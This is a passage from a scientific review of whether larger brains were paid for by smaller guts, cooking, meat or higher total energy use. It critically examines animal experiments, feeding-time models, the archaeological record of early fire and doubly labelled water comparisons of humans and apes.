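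Yao and colleagues combined the sizes of toads' hearts, livers, guts and kidneys into one underlying variable, meant to represent the energy allocated to these organs, and tested whether brain size predicted it. At high altitude the coefficient was −0.40 (standard error 0.18). At middle and low altitudes it was 0.06 and 0.17, and neither differed detectably from zero. This would be expected if organs compete only when energy is short. However, brain size accounted for only 11% of the variation in the combined variable at high altitude, and that variable barely reflected gut size, so any competition was mainly with the heart, liver and kidneys.

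A study of a closely related toad did not replicate the result. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Elevational Variation in Organ Size and Brain–Viscera Energetic Trade-Offs*, examined 167 Minshan toads from three sites between 2,594 and 3,441 metres. Toads with larger brains had larger guts, livers, kidneys and lungs. The only trade-off was between brain size and ovary size, in the 24 females from the middle site. The researchers tested seven organs at each of the three sites, and about one of 21 tests would be significant by chance.

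Deng and colleagues suggest that food may be plentiful at their highest site, because grazing yaks support large numbers of dung beetles, which the toads eat. They did not measure the supply of prey, and their toads were in poorer condition at higher altitudes, which doesn't fit well with plentiful food. The explanation also makes the hypothesis hard to refute without an independent measurement of food, because a trade-off at high altitude can be attributed to scarce food and the lack of one to plentiful food.

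The results depend partly on how researchers measure the gut. *Relationship between brain size and digestive tract length support the expensive-tissue hypothesis* (2022), a study of the swelled-vented frog, also reports a trade-off between brain size and gut length.

| Study | Animals | Gut measure | Link between brain and gut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navarrete and colleagues | 100 mammal species | Mass | None |
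| Tsuboi and colleagues | 54 cichlid species | Length | Negative, very small |
| Liao and colleagues | 116 frog and toad species | Mass | No negative link |
| *Relationship between brain size and digestive tract length* | Swelled-vented frog | Length | Negative |
| Yao and colleagues | Asiatic toad | Dry mass | Little sign of one |
| Deng and colleagues | Minshan toad | Mass | Positive |

Gut mass is a better guide to energy use than gut length, and the studies that weighed the gut give the hypothesis little support. Gut length mostly reflects diet. Plant-eating animals need long guts, and diet may also affect how much a larger brain would help an animal find food. Tsuboi and colleagues tried to remove the effect of diet by sorting their fish into five diet types, but diets also vary within each type.

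### Smaller brains in mountain rodents

Rodents from high mountains give indirect evidence that a shortage of energy can reduce brain size in mammals. Small mammals lose heat quickly in the cold, and thin air limits how fast they can burn fuel. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* (Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) reports braincase volumes from scans of 113 mouse and rat skulls from North America and Africa. North American deer mice and African laminate-toothed rats from high altitudes had smaller braincases for their skull length than those from low altitudes. By the published test statistics, altitude accounted for about 34% of the variation left after adjusting for skull length in the deer mice, and about 10% in the African rats. A third group showed no detectable difference, but it contained only 11 skulls.

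The researchers bred some of the deer mice at sea level from parents caught at 430 or 4,350 metres. These two groups differed more in brain size than wild mice from the same altitudes did, so the difference must be at least partly inherited. Nengovhela and colleagues suggest that thin air makes the brain swell in wild mountain mice, partly hiding the inherited reduction.

However, they did not measure guts, so their results can't show that any other organ gained what the brain lost. They point to earlier work in which highland deer mice had larger organs for supplying oxygen and fuel. If the brain competes with those organs, the trade-off is similar to the one in Asiatic toads and different from the one Aiello and Wheeler proposed.

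### Guppies bred for larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for brain size. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and then dissected the parents. They kept the offspring of pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body length, and did the same in the next generation. They ran the experiment three times in parallel, with 75 pairs in each run, producing three large-brained and three small-brained lines. After two generations, the brains of the large-brained lines were 9% heavier than those of the small-brained lines, with no difference in adult body size.

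Fish from the large-brained lines had smaller guts than fish from the small-brained lines, by 20% in males and 8% in females. They also had 19% fewer offspring. Nobody had selected for gut size or fertility, so this is the strongest evidence in any animal that evolving a larger brain can shrink the gut. But part of the difference in gut size could come from larger guts in the small-brained fish.

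The gut supplies the brain's energy, so an animal with a larger brain and a smaller gut might need to eat more or digest its food better. Kotrschal, Corral‐Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, tested whether large-brained guppies did either. They fed counted pellets to 120 adults over ten days and found no significant difference in how much the large-brained and small-brained fish ate. They then added an indigestible marker to the food, compared the energy in the food with the energy in the droppings, and found that the large-brained fish digested their food no more efficiently.

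These tests were not sensitive enough to rule out compensation, and could have missed an increase in feeding large enough to run a slightly larger brain. Large-brained females ate 25% more pellets on average than small-brained females (46.7 versus 37.4), but each average had a standard error of 7.3. The digestion test used 180 fish, which produced so little waste that the researchers had to pool it into 12 samples.

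Kotrschal and colleagues raised 72 newborn guppies in separate tanks and photographed them every week for ten weeks. Large-brained females grew more slowly than small-brained females, though the survivors were the same size at two years. Large-brained males grew at the normal rate. Since males had the larger reduction in gut size, the two sexes may have made up for the extra energy a larger brain uses in different ways, with males saving more on the gut and females saving partly on growth and offspring. This remains a guess until someone measures the metabolic rates of these fish, as the researchers recommend.

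### Mice bred for a higher metabolic rate

An experiment on mice tested whether changing the energy budget changes the size of the brain. Researchers at the University of Białystok in Poland had bred one line of mice for high BMR and another for low BMR, until the two differed by about 50%. Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities*, compared them with unselected mice and with a line bred for high peak metabolic rate during exercise. The high-BMR mice had larger hearts, livers and kidneys, but their brains were no larger. The paper also describes their guts as larger, although its organ statistics don't include the gut.

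The high-BMR mice were nevertheless better at learning. In an automated cage, mice had to learn which bottle held sugar water and, in a second task, to avoid a bottle of bitter water. The high-BMR mice improved faster in both tasks. They drank no more sugar water than the other mice and were no more active, so thirst or restlessness does not explain the difference. Connections between neurons in slices of their hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories, also strengthened more after repeated stimulation.

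Breeding had raised *B* in the budget formula, but the mice did not use the extra energy for more brain tissue. They may have used some of it to fuel more activity in the same amount of tissue. In *Evolution of cellular architecture and function of the hippocampus*, Goncerzewicz, Bonda-Ostaszewska and colleagues (2025) found that the hippocampus was the same size in high-BMR, low-BMR and unselected mice. In the high-BMR mice, it contained more of an enzyme that cells use to release energy, and its neurons were more densely packed than in unselected mice. One region also had more of the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals.

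The evidence for these differences in the hippocampus is weak. The experiment had only one high-BMR line, one low-BMR line and four unselected lines, and a difference between two lines can arise by chance as they breed separately. The correct statistical test therefore treats each line, rather than each mouse, as one observation, and it gives a borderline *p* value of 0.05 for the density of neurons. Treating each mouse as independent evidence would have given a *p* value below 0.001, but Goncerzewicz and colleagues explain why that would have been wrong. Neuron density also did not differ significantly between the high-BMR and low-BMR mice, so it can't by itself explain why the high-BMR mice learned better.

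If enzyme levels do reflect energy use, brain size is an incomplete measure of how much energy a brain needs. The comparisons across species all use size, so they would miss a species whose brain had become more active without growing.

The mice are weaker evidence against the expensive-tissue hypothesis than Goncerzewicz and colleagues suggest in their 2022 paper. Nobody selected the mice for larger brains, so the experiment can't show whether their guts would have shrunk if their brains had grown. The mice also all ate the same food, whereas Aiello and Wheeler thought a richer diet let the gut shrink. Goncerzewicz and colleagues acknowledge the diet problem, but reply that guppies showed the trade-off without a change in food, and that high-BMR mice have enough spare digestive capacity to manage with a smaller gut.

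### Comparison across species and selection within one

Comparing species shows which combinations of organ sizes evolved over millions of years, under real predation and food shortages. It can't easily show which organ changed first, or whether a new diet changed both.

In a selection experiment the breeder decides which trait to change, so if the gut shrinks in all the lines bred for larger brains, selection for brain size is almost certainly the cause. But the gut need not have shrunk because energy was short. Some genes affect the development of several organs, and a variant that enlarges the brain could shrink the gut even in an animal with unlimited food. Varying the food supply would help to separate these explanations, because competition for energy should weaken when food is plentiful. Neither the guppy nor the mouse experiment did this.

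Selection over two or three generations also acts mostly on genetic variants the animals already have. Over more generations, new mutations might enlarge the brain without affecting the gut. Isler and van Schaik accept the guppy result as proof that the trade-off can happen, but not as an explanation of what happened in any wild species. They add that such experiments are practical only in small animals that reproduce quickly, and that large, long-lived, social animals may respond differently. The results from the guppies and the 100 mammals are therefore compatible. Selection for a larger brain can reduce the gut, but most mammals with large brains seem to have got the energy in some other way.

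### Would cold-blooded animals show the trade-off more clearly?

Tsuboi and colleagues argue that energy should limit brain size more tightly in cold-blooded animals than in mammals and birds. Cold-blooded animals' brain tissue uses about as much energy per gram as that of mammals and birds, but their bodies use less than a tenth as much overall. A 1 kg mammal uses about 3.4 W at rest, so a cold-blooded animal of the same weight might use 0.34 W. If brain tissue uses 11.2 W per kilogram in both, an extra gram adds 0.3% to the mammal's energy use and 3% to the cold-blooded animal's. The difference grows in cold weather, because the energy use of a cold-blooded animal's brain falls less than that of the rest of its body.

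This could explain why guppies showed a trade-off that mammals did not. Mammals and birds might also be able to increase their total energy budget more easily, as the link between brain size and BMR in mammals suggests. But the trade-off did not appear in the 116 species of frogs and toads, as it should have if cold blood were enough to produce it.

The argument also depends on measuring brain tissue in grams. Cold-blooded animals have small brains, and Yao and colleagues estimate that the central nervous system uses 2–8% of basal metabolism in most vertebrates. Making a brain 10% larger would add less than 1% to the animal's energy use, which a little more food could supply. The same increase would add about 2% in a living human, whose brain uses a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Human ancestors also had to support an increase far larger than 10%. Tripling a brain that uses 8% of basal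 metabolism adds 16% to the animal's energy use, many times more than the 9% difference in brain size between the guppy lines would add to a guppy's energy use.

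## Did cooking supply the energy for a larger brain?

If most large-brained mammals did not fuel their brains by saving energy on their guts, human ancestors may have got more energy from their food. Richard Wrangham, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, has argued since the 1990s that they did so by cooking it. His cooking hypothesis starts with *Homo erectus*, which appeared about 1.9 million years ago with a larger body and brain than earlier hominins but smaller teeth and, Wrangham thinks, a smaller gut. It needed more energy but was worse at chewing and digesting tough raw food, so Wrangham infers that it was already eating cooked food.

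Carmody and Wrangham (2009) argue that heat makes plants and meat easier to chew and lets the body digest a larger share of them, which raises their net energy value. Digesting cooked food also takes less energy. The idea is compatible with a smaller gut, and Carmody and Wrangham note that Aiello and Wheeler had described cooking in 1995 as a way of moving part of digestion outside the body.

By the estimates given earlier, the extra brain tissue of a 65-kg man uses between 9.5 and 13 W, or 200 to 270 kcal a day. A young adult of that weight uses about 2,300 kcal a day, so cooking would have to raise the energy people got from their food by only roughly a tenth, after subtracting the energy spent gathering fuel and tending the fire.

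### Raw and cooked food in mice

Calorie tables can't show whether cooking increases the energy an eater gets from food. In the Harvard Gazette article *Why cooking counts* (2011), Rachel Carmody, then a doctoral student at Harvard, explained that the standard method of counting calories includes energy that gut bacteria use and doesn't subtract the energy the body spends on digestion. Carmody therefore fed mice raw and cooked food and weighed the mice.

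In *Energetic significance of food processing*, Carmody, Weintraub and colleagues fed 17 adult mice jewel yams, a starchy root, in four forms (raw or cooked, whole or pounded). Each mouse ate as much as it liked of one form for four days, then had six days of ordinary chow before the next. The mice lost an average of 4.3 g on raw whole yams and 3.8 g on raw pounded yams, but kept their weight on cooked ones. KNAU (2011), an American public radio station, reported that the mice lost 10 to 15% of their body weight in four days on raw sweet potato. When hungry mice could choose among the four forms, all 17 took their first bite from a cooked portion.

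Experiments with meat have given conflicting results. In an early trial, Carmody, Cone and colleagues, in *Cooking and the net energy value of meat*, fed 24 young mice raw or microwaved steak with a ration of chow for 40 days. Mice on raw steak gained 9.6 g and mice on cooked steak gained 9.7 g, but those on cooked steak ate 8% more calories. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they considered whether freezing, drying or too much lean protein had hidden a benefit of cooking.

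Carmody, Weintraub and Wrangham then got a positive result in *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing* (2011). They fed adult mice meat or sweet potato in the same four forms, and adjusted for how much each mouse ate and how far it ran on its wheel. Cooking benefited body mass on both foods, and by more than pounding did. With meat, the benefit was a smaller weight loss, because mice lose weight on meat alone. Groopman (2015) extended the tests to fatty food and also found a gain from cooking.

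A Brazilian group could not reproduce the result for meat. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, followed Carmody's protocol and gave adult mice either raw or roasted beef for four days. Both groups lost about 2 g on the first day and then held steady. The mice on roasted beef ate more than those on raw beef and needed more meat for a given change in weight. The researchers think roasting melted away some of the fat.

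Two of these three trials with meat found no benefit from cooking, and in both the mice needed more cooked meat than raw to reach the same weight. Body weight is also a crude measure over four days, because it changes with water and gut contents. The benefit of cooking starch is well established, at least in mice, but the benefit of cooking meat is doubtful. The hypothesis therefore depends on how much of the early human diet was starch.

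*A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2025) cites rough estimates that cooking makes the starch in plant foods 14–23% more digestible, the protein 12.7% and the fat 3.7%. About half the calories in large animals come from fat, so the average gain for meat is about 8%. On 2,300 kcal of meat a day, that is about 185 kcal, nearly enough to meet the lowest estimate of the extra brain tissue's energy needs. A diet of pure starch would yield an extra 320 to 530 kcal, which is more than enough.

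Ben-Dor and Barkai conclude that cooking could not recover the energy spent on a fire, which they put in the high hundreds of kilocalories an hour. Their own figures don't support this for meat, where they estimate that cooking adds about 1,200 kcal for each hour of hunting. For plants, the gain is only a few hundred kilocalories per hour of gathering. But that is the gain on one person's gathering, and a fire could cook a whole group's food. If ten people share the fire, each has to recover only a tenth of the energy spent on it.

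### The energy a neuron uses

Experiments on mice can show that cooking adds energy, but not that human ancestors needed the extra energy. In *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) tried to show that they did by calculating how many hours a day a primate must eat to support a given body and brain.

For the brain, they used Herculano-Houzel's figure of 6 kcal a day per billion neurons. It comes from six species: mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human. For each species, she multiplied glucose use per gram of brain by brain mass, then divided by the number of neurons. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but glucose use per neuron varied only 1.4-fold across the six species.

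Larger primate brains have more neurons, each about the same size as those in smaller brains. If each neuron uses the same energy, a brain three times as large uses three times as much. Earlier work estimated that brain energy use rises with brain mass to the power 0.85, so tripling brain mass would multiply energy use by only about 2.5.

A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that contains about 80% of all neurons. A single average per neuron therefore works only if the cortex and cerebellum keep roughly the same proportion of neurons in every species, which Herculano-Houzel says they do. The average also slightly overstates energy use in humans, giving 516 kcal a day, compared with about 485 from the human glucose measurement alone.

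### How many hours would a human spend eating raw food?

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel combined the figure for neurons with the textbook line for a mammal's energy use at rest and a line for how much energy a primate takes in per hour of feeding. With *M* for body mass in kilograms and *N* for billions of neurons:

body = 70 × *M*^0.75 kcal a day

brain = 6 × *N* kcal a day

intake = 25.352 × *M*^0.526 kcal per hour of feeding

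An animal that feeds for *H* hours a day breaks even when intake matches use:

*H* × 25.352 × *M*^0.526 = 70 × *M*^0.75 + 6 × *N*

For a body of 65 kg and 86 billion neurons, the body uses 1,602 kcal a day and the brain 516, for a total of 2,118. The intake line gives 228 kcal an hour, so

*H* = 2,118 / 228 ≈ 9.3 hours

About 7.0 of those hours feed the body and 2.3 feed the brain.

The equation also implies a limit on body size. Energy needs rise with body mass to the power 0.75, but hourly intake rises only to the power 0.526, so a bigger animal has to eat for longer. A primate that eats for 10 hours a day could weigh at most 313 kg, even if its brain used no energy. The energy its neurons use lowers that limit, and Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel think this is why the largest apes have small brains for their size. A gorilla with a brain making up 2% of its body mass, as ours does,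 would need another 733 kcal a day, which would take another 2 hours and 12 minutes of feeding.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel take about 8 hours of feeding a day as the most a great ape can sustain. Gorillas average nearly 8 hours and sometimes reach 10, and when rain interrupts a meal they make up the time by resting less. Orangutans lose weight when food is scarce. In the researchers' model, *Australopithecus afarensis* and *Homo habilis* would have needed 7.3 to 7.5 hours a day on raw food, *Homo erectus* more than 8, and Neanderthals and modern humans more than 9. They conclude that *Homo erectus* probably could not have lived on an ape's raw diet, and that cooking removed the limit.

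### Where the intake figure comes from

The researchers estimated these primates' energy intake rather than measuring it. For each of 11 species, they calculated the animal's expected daily energy needs from its body mass, then divided by the hours a day that field workers had seen it feeding. A gorilla of 124.7 kg should need about 2,610 kcal a day, and observers reported 7.8 hours of feeding, so its estimated intake was 335 kcal an hour. The intake line is fitted to these 11 estimates.

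The body's 7.0 hours therefore mostly reflect observed feeding times, because the constant 70 appears in both the energy need and the inferred intake and cancels out. If every primate really used 103 × *M*^0.75 instead, the inferred intake would rise in proportion. The body would still take 7.0 hours, but the brain's share would fall from 2.3 hours to 1.5. The equation in effect predicts that a 65-kg ape would feed for about 7 hours, then adds time for a human brain.

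This also weakens one of the model's successes. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel find it remarkable that baboons, chimpanzees and orangutans fall close to the curves for their actual feeding times. But the line was fitted to data that included those feeding times, so any reasonable fit would put most species near their own values.

The model fits the gorilla worst. It requires 8.8 hours of feeding a day, but observers reported 7.8. It also implies that a primate feeding for 8 hours a day could weigh at most 115.5 kg, which is less than the gorilla in the dataset weighs. The conclusion about humans depends on the difference between the 9.3 hours they would require and a limit of about 8, which is not much larger than the one-hour error for the gorilla. With the earlier estimate of 17 to 20 W for the human brain, the human requirement falls to between 8.6 and 8.8 hours.

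In National Geographic's *Why don't apes have bigger brains?*, Karin Isler raised a more basic objection, that the model ignores diet quality. Females of the other great apes are smaller than women, so in Isler's view the argument depends mainly on gorillas, which eat a lot of leaves and must eat for longer to get the same energy. That alone might explain their small brains. A hominin that ate better food than a gorilla would be above the intake line without cooking.

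Under the model's assumptions, to support a human body and brain on 8 hours of feeding a day, a person needs to take in 265 kcal an hour instead of 228, an increase of only 16%. Cooked starch might provide that increase, but so might a modest change in diet.

### The same calculation with hunter-gatherers

Cornélio and colleagues changed two of the assumptions. They raised the body's energy use to 103 × *M*^0.75, because an animal that searches for food all day uses more than one at rest. They also replaced the intake line with a fixed return, whatever the body size, and took 500 kcal an hour as a plausible value. For the same 65-kg person with 86 billion neurons, the body now uses 2,358 kcal a day and the brain 516, so

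*H* = 2,874 / 500 ≈ 5.7 hours

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them makes the difference.

| Body's energy use | Hours at 228 kcal an hour | Hours at 500 kcal an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 70 × *M*^0.75 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 103 × *M*^0.75 | 12.6 | 5.7 |

The higher energy use makes the problem worse, so the reduction comes entirely from the hourly return. With these energy needs, anyone who gets more than 359 kcal an hour can meet them in 8 hours.

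The estimated energy needs are probably too high. Cornélio and colleagues derived the constant 103 from a standard formula for a living man, multiplying his BMR of 1,621 kcal by 1.55 to allow for moderate activity. That total already includes the energy used by a human brain, so adding 516 kcal for the brain counts it twice. Without the double counting, the answer is 4.7 hours.

The return of 500 kcal an hour is harder to defend. It is near the low end of a range of 430 to 1,000 that Cornélio and colleagues derived from reports that the Hadza of Tanzania and the Bushmen of the Kalahari forage for 3 to 5 hours a day and get 2,140 to 3,000 kcal. But these people cook and have better tools than *Homo erectus* had. Their hours also cover finding food, while the hours for apes cover eating it. The calculation shows that people who forage as well as modern hunter-gatherers can get enough energy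 for a large brain, but not that anyone could have done so well on raw food 1.9 million years ago, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Cornélio and colleagues also dispute that body and brain compete for energy. They calculate that a 110-kg gorilla could lose 10 kg and, on the same food, support 60 billion neurons instead of 33 billion. This is still a trade-off, though a small loss of body mass allows many more neurons. The result depends on the lighter gorilla eating as much per day as before. If intake falls with body mass as in the 2012 model, losing 10 kg would free enough energy for only about 10 billion extra neurons.

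### Pounding, slicing and meat

Stone tools are older than any good evidence of fire, and they too can improve food. Pounding breaks up plant fibres and muscle, but Carmody's mice lost almost as much weight on pounded raw yams as on whole ones. *Contributions of Food Processing to Dietary Energy Harvest* (Carmody 2013), a later summary of this research, describes non-thermal processing more favourably, as a real source of energy from both plants and meat.

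Slicing food may help more by saving time than by adding calories. Cornélio and colleagues cite experiments by Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman, who found that preparing meat and roots with simple stone tools reduced the number of chews and the total force needed to eat them. A person who chews less eats more food in an hour, which in the feeding-time model matters as much as getting more energy from each bite.

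Meat is the main alternative explanation to cooking, and it fits the timing better, because hominins were eating it by at least 2.5 million years ago, well before the brain's rapid growth. One hippopotamus could feed 25 people for 22 days. Ben-Dor and Barkai compiled data on recent hunter-gatherers and found that gathering plants yielded an average of 1,443 kcal per hour, while hunting animals over 100 kg outside rainforests yielded 16,269. The hunting figure comes from only eight records, with a 95% range from 5,424 to 27,113, and the hunters mostly had bows, which *Homo erectus* lacked. Even so, the bottom of that range is well above the yield from plants.

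Wrangham doubts that raw meat could have supplied enough energy, and Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel agree because raw meat is hard to chew. However, slicing makes meat easier to chew, and marrow and brains hardly need chewing. Wrangham told National Geographic that settling the question would require estimates of how quickly primates can digest raw animal foods. In 2011 Carmody's team presented cooking as a complement to meat-eating, since it would raise the value of whatever people already ate. The cooking and meat-eating explanations are hard to test separately because both predict softer, richer food and smaller teeth.

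Ben-Dor and Barkai propose that early humans first used fire to smoke meat and to keep predators away from large carcasses. Fire could then have increased the energy people got from hunting even if they ate their meat raw. As support, they list nine early sites or layers with claimed traces of fire, all associated with large animals. But large animals are common at sites of this period, and the researchers did not compare these sites with others that lack fire, because traces of fire survive so poorly. People who kept a fire burning beside a carcass could also have cooked on it.

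### When did people first control fire?

If cooking enabled the brain growth that began about 2 million years ago, people must have controlled fire by then or very soon after. Cornélio and colleagues graded the early evidence for controlled fire using a scheme from the 1980s. Evidence at a site is strong if hearths, burnt food or similar remains clearly occur with human bones or tools, weak if the connection is unclear, and very weak if a natural fire could have left the traces.

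| Years ago | Site | Traces of fire | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 million | Yuanmou, China | Charcoal, possibly burnt bone | Very weak |
| 1.55–1.4 million | Koobi Fora, Kenya | Reddened ground, possibly burnt stone | Very weak |
| 1.4 million | Chesowanja, Kenya | Baked clay | Very weak |
| 1.2 million | Swartkrans, South Africa | Burnt bone | Weak |
| 1 million | Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa | Ash, burnt bone | Weak |
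| 790,000 | Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, Israel | Hearths and tools | Strong |
| 400,000 | Schöningen, Germany | Fire-hardened wood, burnt food | Strong |

Gesher Benot Ya'aqov was a lakeside camp where people kept hearths in the same area over many generations and left burnt nuts. Cornélio and colleagues accept the site's date as a reasonable one for the start of cooking, though they add that the fires might have been for light, warmth or protection. Carmody, Dannemann and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet*, call Wonderwerk the oldest widely accepted case, while a recent paper on fire in Britain lists even Gesher Benot Ya'aqov among the sites that are difficult to interpret. Even by the earliest of these dates, good evidence of fire begins about 900,000 years after *Homo erectus* appeared.

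*Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) is about Barnham in Suffolk, where people lived beside a pond more than 400,000 years ago. Being able to make fire, rather than only use it, lets people cook whenever they have food. People who can't strike a spark and depend on lightning have to find a wildfire and then keep its embers alive.

The excavators found a patch of reddened clay about 55 by 30 cm, with four heat-shattered handaxes. Some of the sediment had reached more than 750 °C. In the laboratory, the team heated unburnt clay from the site. Its magnetic properties came closest to those of the patch after 12 or more heatings of four hours each, which suggests that people returned to the same spot. The mix of burnt chemical residues also resembled that of a localized wood fire and did not follow the local record of wildfires.

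The evidence for fire-making is two small pieces of pyrite, an iron mineral that gives off sparks when it hits flint. Pyrite is very rare in the area, and geologists found none among more than 33,000 stones sampled nearby, so Davis and colleagues infer that people carried it in. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for a hearth, because one piece lay among heated flints about 45 m from the patch of clay, and the other lay on the surface of the ancient soil and may have moved. Still, the Barnham find is some 350,000 years older than the previous oldest direct evidence of fire-making, a set of Neanderthal handaxes from France about 50,000 years old.

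Barnham has no burnt bone, because bone does not survive in that part of the site, so the link to cooking is inferred from the fire. The University of Liverpool's *Research shows humans making fire 350,000 years earlier than thought* (2025) goes beyond the finds when it describes how softer food freed energy from the gut to fuel the brain.

### Can missing evidence be explained?

Supporters of early cooking reply that old fires rarely leave a trace. Wind and water carry off ash and charcoal, baked soil erodes, and a burnt tool may have been burnt by a wildfire. Small cooking fires would be the hardest to detect. Missing hearths therefore don't prove that there were no fires. But poor preservation explains the European record less well, because people lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years before clear signs of fire become common around 400,000 years ago. If preservation were the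 whole explanation, some of the earlier European sites should have kept a hearth too.

Wrangham and Carmody therefore rely more on biology. They argue that living people can't get enough energy from raw wild foods, even with meat, and that the small teeth of *Homo erectus* suggest it already depended on cooked food. They also point to experiments in which great apes preferred cooked food and were willing to wait for it, so cooking would probably have followed soon after the control of fire. But people's dependence on cooking today is weak evidence of when that dependence began, and eating sliced meat could also explain the smaller teeth.

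Carmody and colleagues used genetic evidence to estimate a minimum age for adaptation to cooked food. They fed 24 mice raw or cooked beef or sweet potato for five days and identified the liver genes whose activity changed with cooking. Many of these genes also differ in activity between humans and other primates, and more of them than expected by chance had signs of natural selection in the human lineage. The changes arose before our ancestors separated from those of Neanderthals and Denisovans, an extinct group related to Neanderthals, so the researchers conclude that adaptation to cooked food began at least 275,000 years ago. However, there were only four mice on each diet, and selection may have acted on these genes for reasons other than cooking. The date is compatible with fire at Gesher Benot Ya'aqov and does not require fire any earlier than that.

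A later role for cooking fits the dates better. Davis and colleagues link fire-making to the period from about 500,000 to 300,000 years ago, when brains approached their modern size. In Aiello's data, brain size had been roughly level for a long time before that, so a second rise would coincide with the spread of fire. But Cornélio and colleagues find that the largest brain volumes rose at a steady rate over 4 million years, with no change when fire appeared. They think larger brains led to the control of fire. The dates alone can't rule that out, since people with larger brains may have been the first who could keep a fire going.

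## Do humans use more energy than other apes?

A population that takes in more energy year after year must also use more, because fat stores can't grow forever. If meat, cooking or better foraging supplied the energy for a larger brain, humans should have a higher total energy expenditure (TEE) than other apes of the same size. Measurements with doubly labelled water show that they do, by several hundred kilocalories a day. Researchers still disagree about whether humans use the extra energy mainly at rest or in activity, and about why other apes use less.

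### How doubly labelled water measures energy use

Doubly labelled water shows how much carbon dioxide a body produces from how much faster it loses heavy oxygen than heavy hydrogen. The calculation also requires the amount of water in the body, which researchers work out from how far the dose is diluted. They measure the dilution and the losses in samples of urine or saliva. In the protocol in Duke University's *Energy expenditure*, the last sample comes 7 to 14 days after the dose. Leaving out some small corrections,

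carbon dioxide produced = (*N* / 2) × (*k*ₒ − *k*ₕ)

where *N* is the amount of body water in moles, and *k*ₒ and *k*ₕ are the fractions of the heavy oxygen and heavy hydrogen that the body loses each day. The division by two is there because each molecule of carbon dioxide carries away two oxygen atoms.

For example, someone with 40 litres of body water has about 2,220 moles of it. If that person loses 12% of the heavy oxygen and 10% of the heavy hydrogen each day, their body produces about 22 moles of carbon dioxide a day, or about 500 litres. On an ordinary diet, each litre corresponds to about 5.7 kcal, so their TEE is roughly 2,850 kcal a day.

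The result depends on a small difference between two similar rates, so in this example a 1% error in the oxygen rate would change the TEE by 6%. Converting the result to calories also requires an assumption about diet, because burning fat produces less carbon dioxide per calorie than burning sugar. The method gives only a total, so researchers have to measure or estimate separately how much energy the body used at rest. Most of the disagreements below are about those estimates.

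### People compared with apes in zoos and sanctuaries

In 2016 a team led by the anthropologist Herman Pontzer published measurements of daily energy use in 141 people and 56 apes: 27 chimpanzees, 8 bonobos, 10 gorillas and 11 orangutans. The apes lived in zoos and sanctuaries, and all the subjects followed their normal routines for seven to ten days. After adjusting for body size and physical activity, the team found that humans used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans.

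Humans use about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos. This is about twice the 196 kcal a day (9.5 W) that the extra brain tissue uses in Aiello and Wheeler's calculation, and it also exceeds the higher estimate of 270 kcal. The increase in total energy use could therefore have supplied a larger brain without any reduction in the gut. A smaller gut may still have contributed, because humans also have children more often than apes do, and some of the same 400 kcal has to support that.

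The ranking of the other apes is less certain. *Chimpanzee Energetics, Ecology, and Evolution* (Pontzer, Brown and colleagues, 2016) reported that chimpanzees and bonobos used significantly more energy than orangutans. They also used more than gorillas, but that difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.22). According to Research Features, Pontzer had earlier found that orangutans use less energy for their body mass than any other mammal measured except the tree sloth.

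Pontzer told Cosmos that the human excess came mainly from a higher basal metabolic rate (BMR), not from more activity. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that humans use more energy in total. The chimpanzee BMRs came from experiments in the 1930s, mostly on juveniles, and the team extended a line fitted to these data to estimate the adults' rates. The BMR data included only one orangutan, a young one, and no gorillas. Human children did, however, have higher BMRs than chimpanzees of similar age.

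For adults, the size of the difference depends on which human estimate one uses. The chimpanzee line gives about 1,510 kcal a day for a 65-kg animal. Aiello and Wheeler's 65-kg man has a BMR of about 1,870 kcal, which is 360 more. But the Mifflin–St Jeor equation, a standard formula for resting energy needs based on weight, height, age and sex, gives about 1,570 kcal for a 30-year-old man of that weight who is 170 cm tall, which is only 60 more. The difference would be larger between a human and a chimpanzee with the same amount of lean tissue, because people carry more fat.

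### Energy use compared with what a mammal should need

Yegian and colleagues compared humans and apes with mammals in general. They collected resting rates for 476 species of legged mammal and total rates for 96, and fitted lines that allow for body mass, the temperature of each species' habitat and ancestry. In kilojoules a day (4.184 kJ make 1 kcal), with mass *M* in kilograms and temperature *T* in °C, the lines are

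expected resting use = 299 × *M*^0.72 × 10^(−0.0057*T*)

expected total use = 1,016 × *M*^0.72 × 10^(−0.0132*T*)

The difference between the two is the expected energy use in activity, which here includes digestion. Fat needs little energy at rest, so for resting use they replaced *M* with 1.05 times the fat-free mass, the weight of a typical lean mammal with that much lean tissue. For activity they kept the whole body mass, because an animal has to carry its fat.

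Dividing an animal's actual energy use by its expected use gives a quotient. A quotient of 1 means the animal uses as much energy as an average mammal of its size in a similar climate.

| Group | Total | Resting | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemurs and their relatives | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| Monkeys | 0.96 | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| Chimpanzees | 0.96 | 1.48 | 0.49 |
| Hadza foragers, Tanzania | 1.42 | 1.64 | 1.24 |

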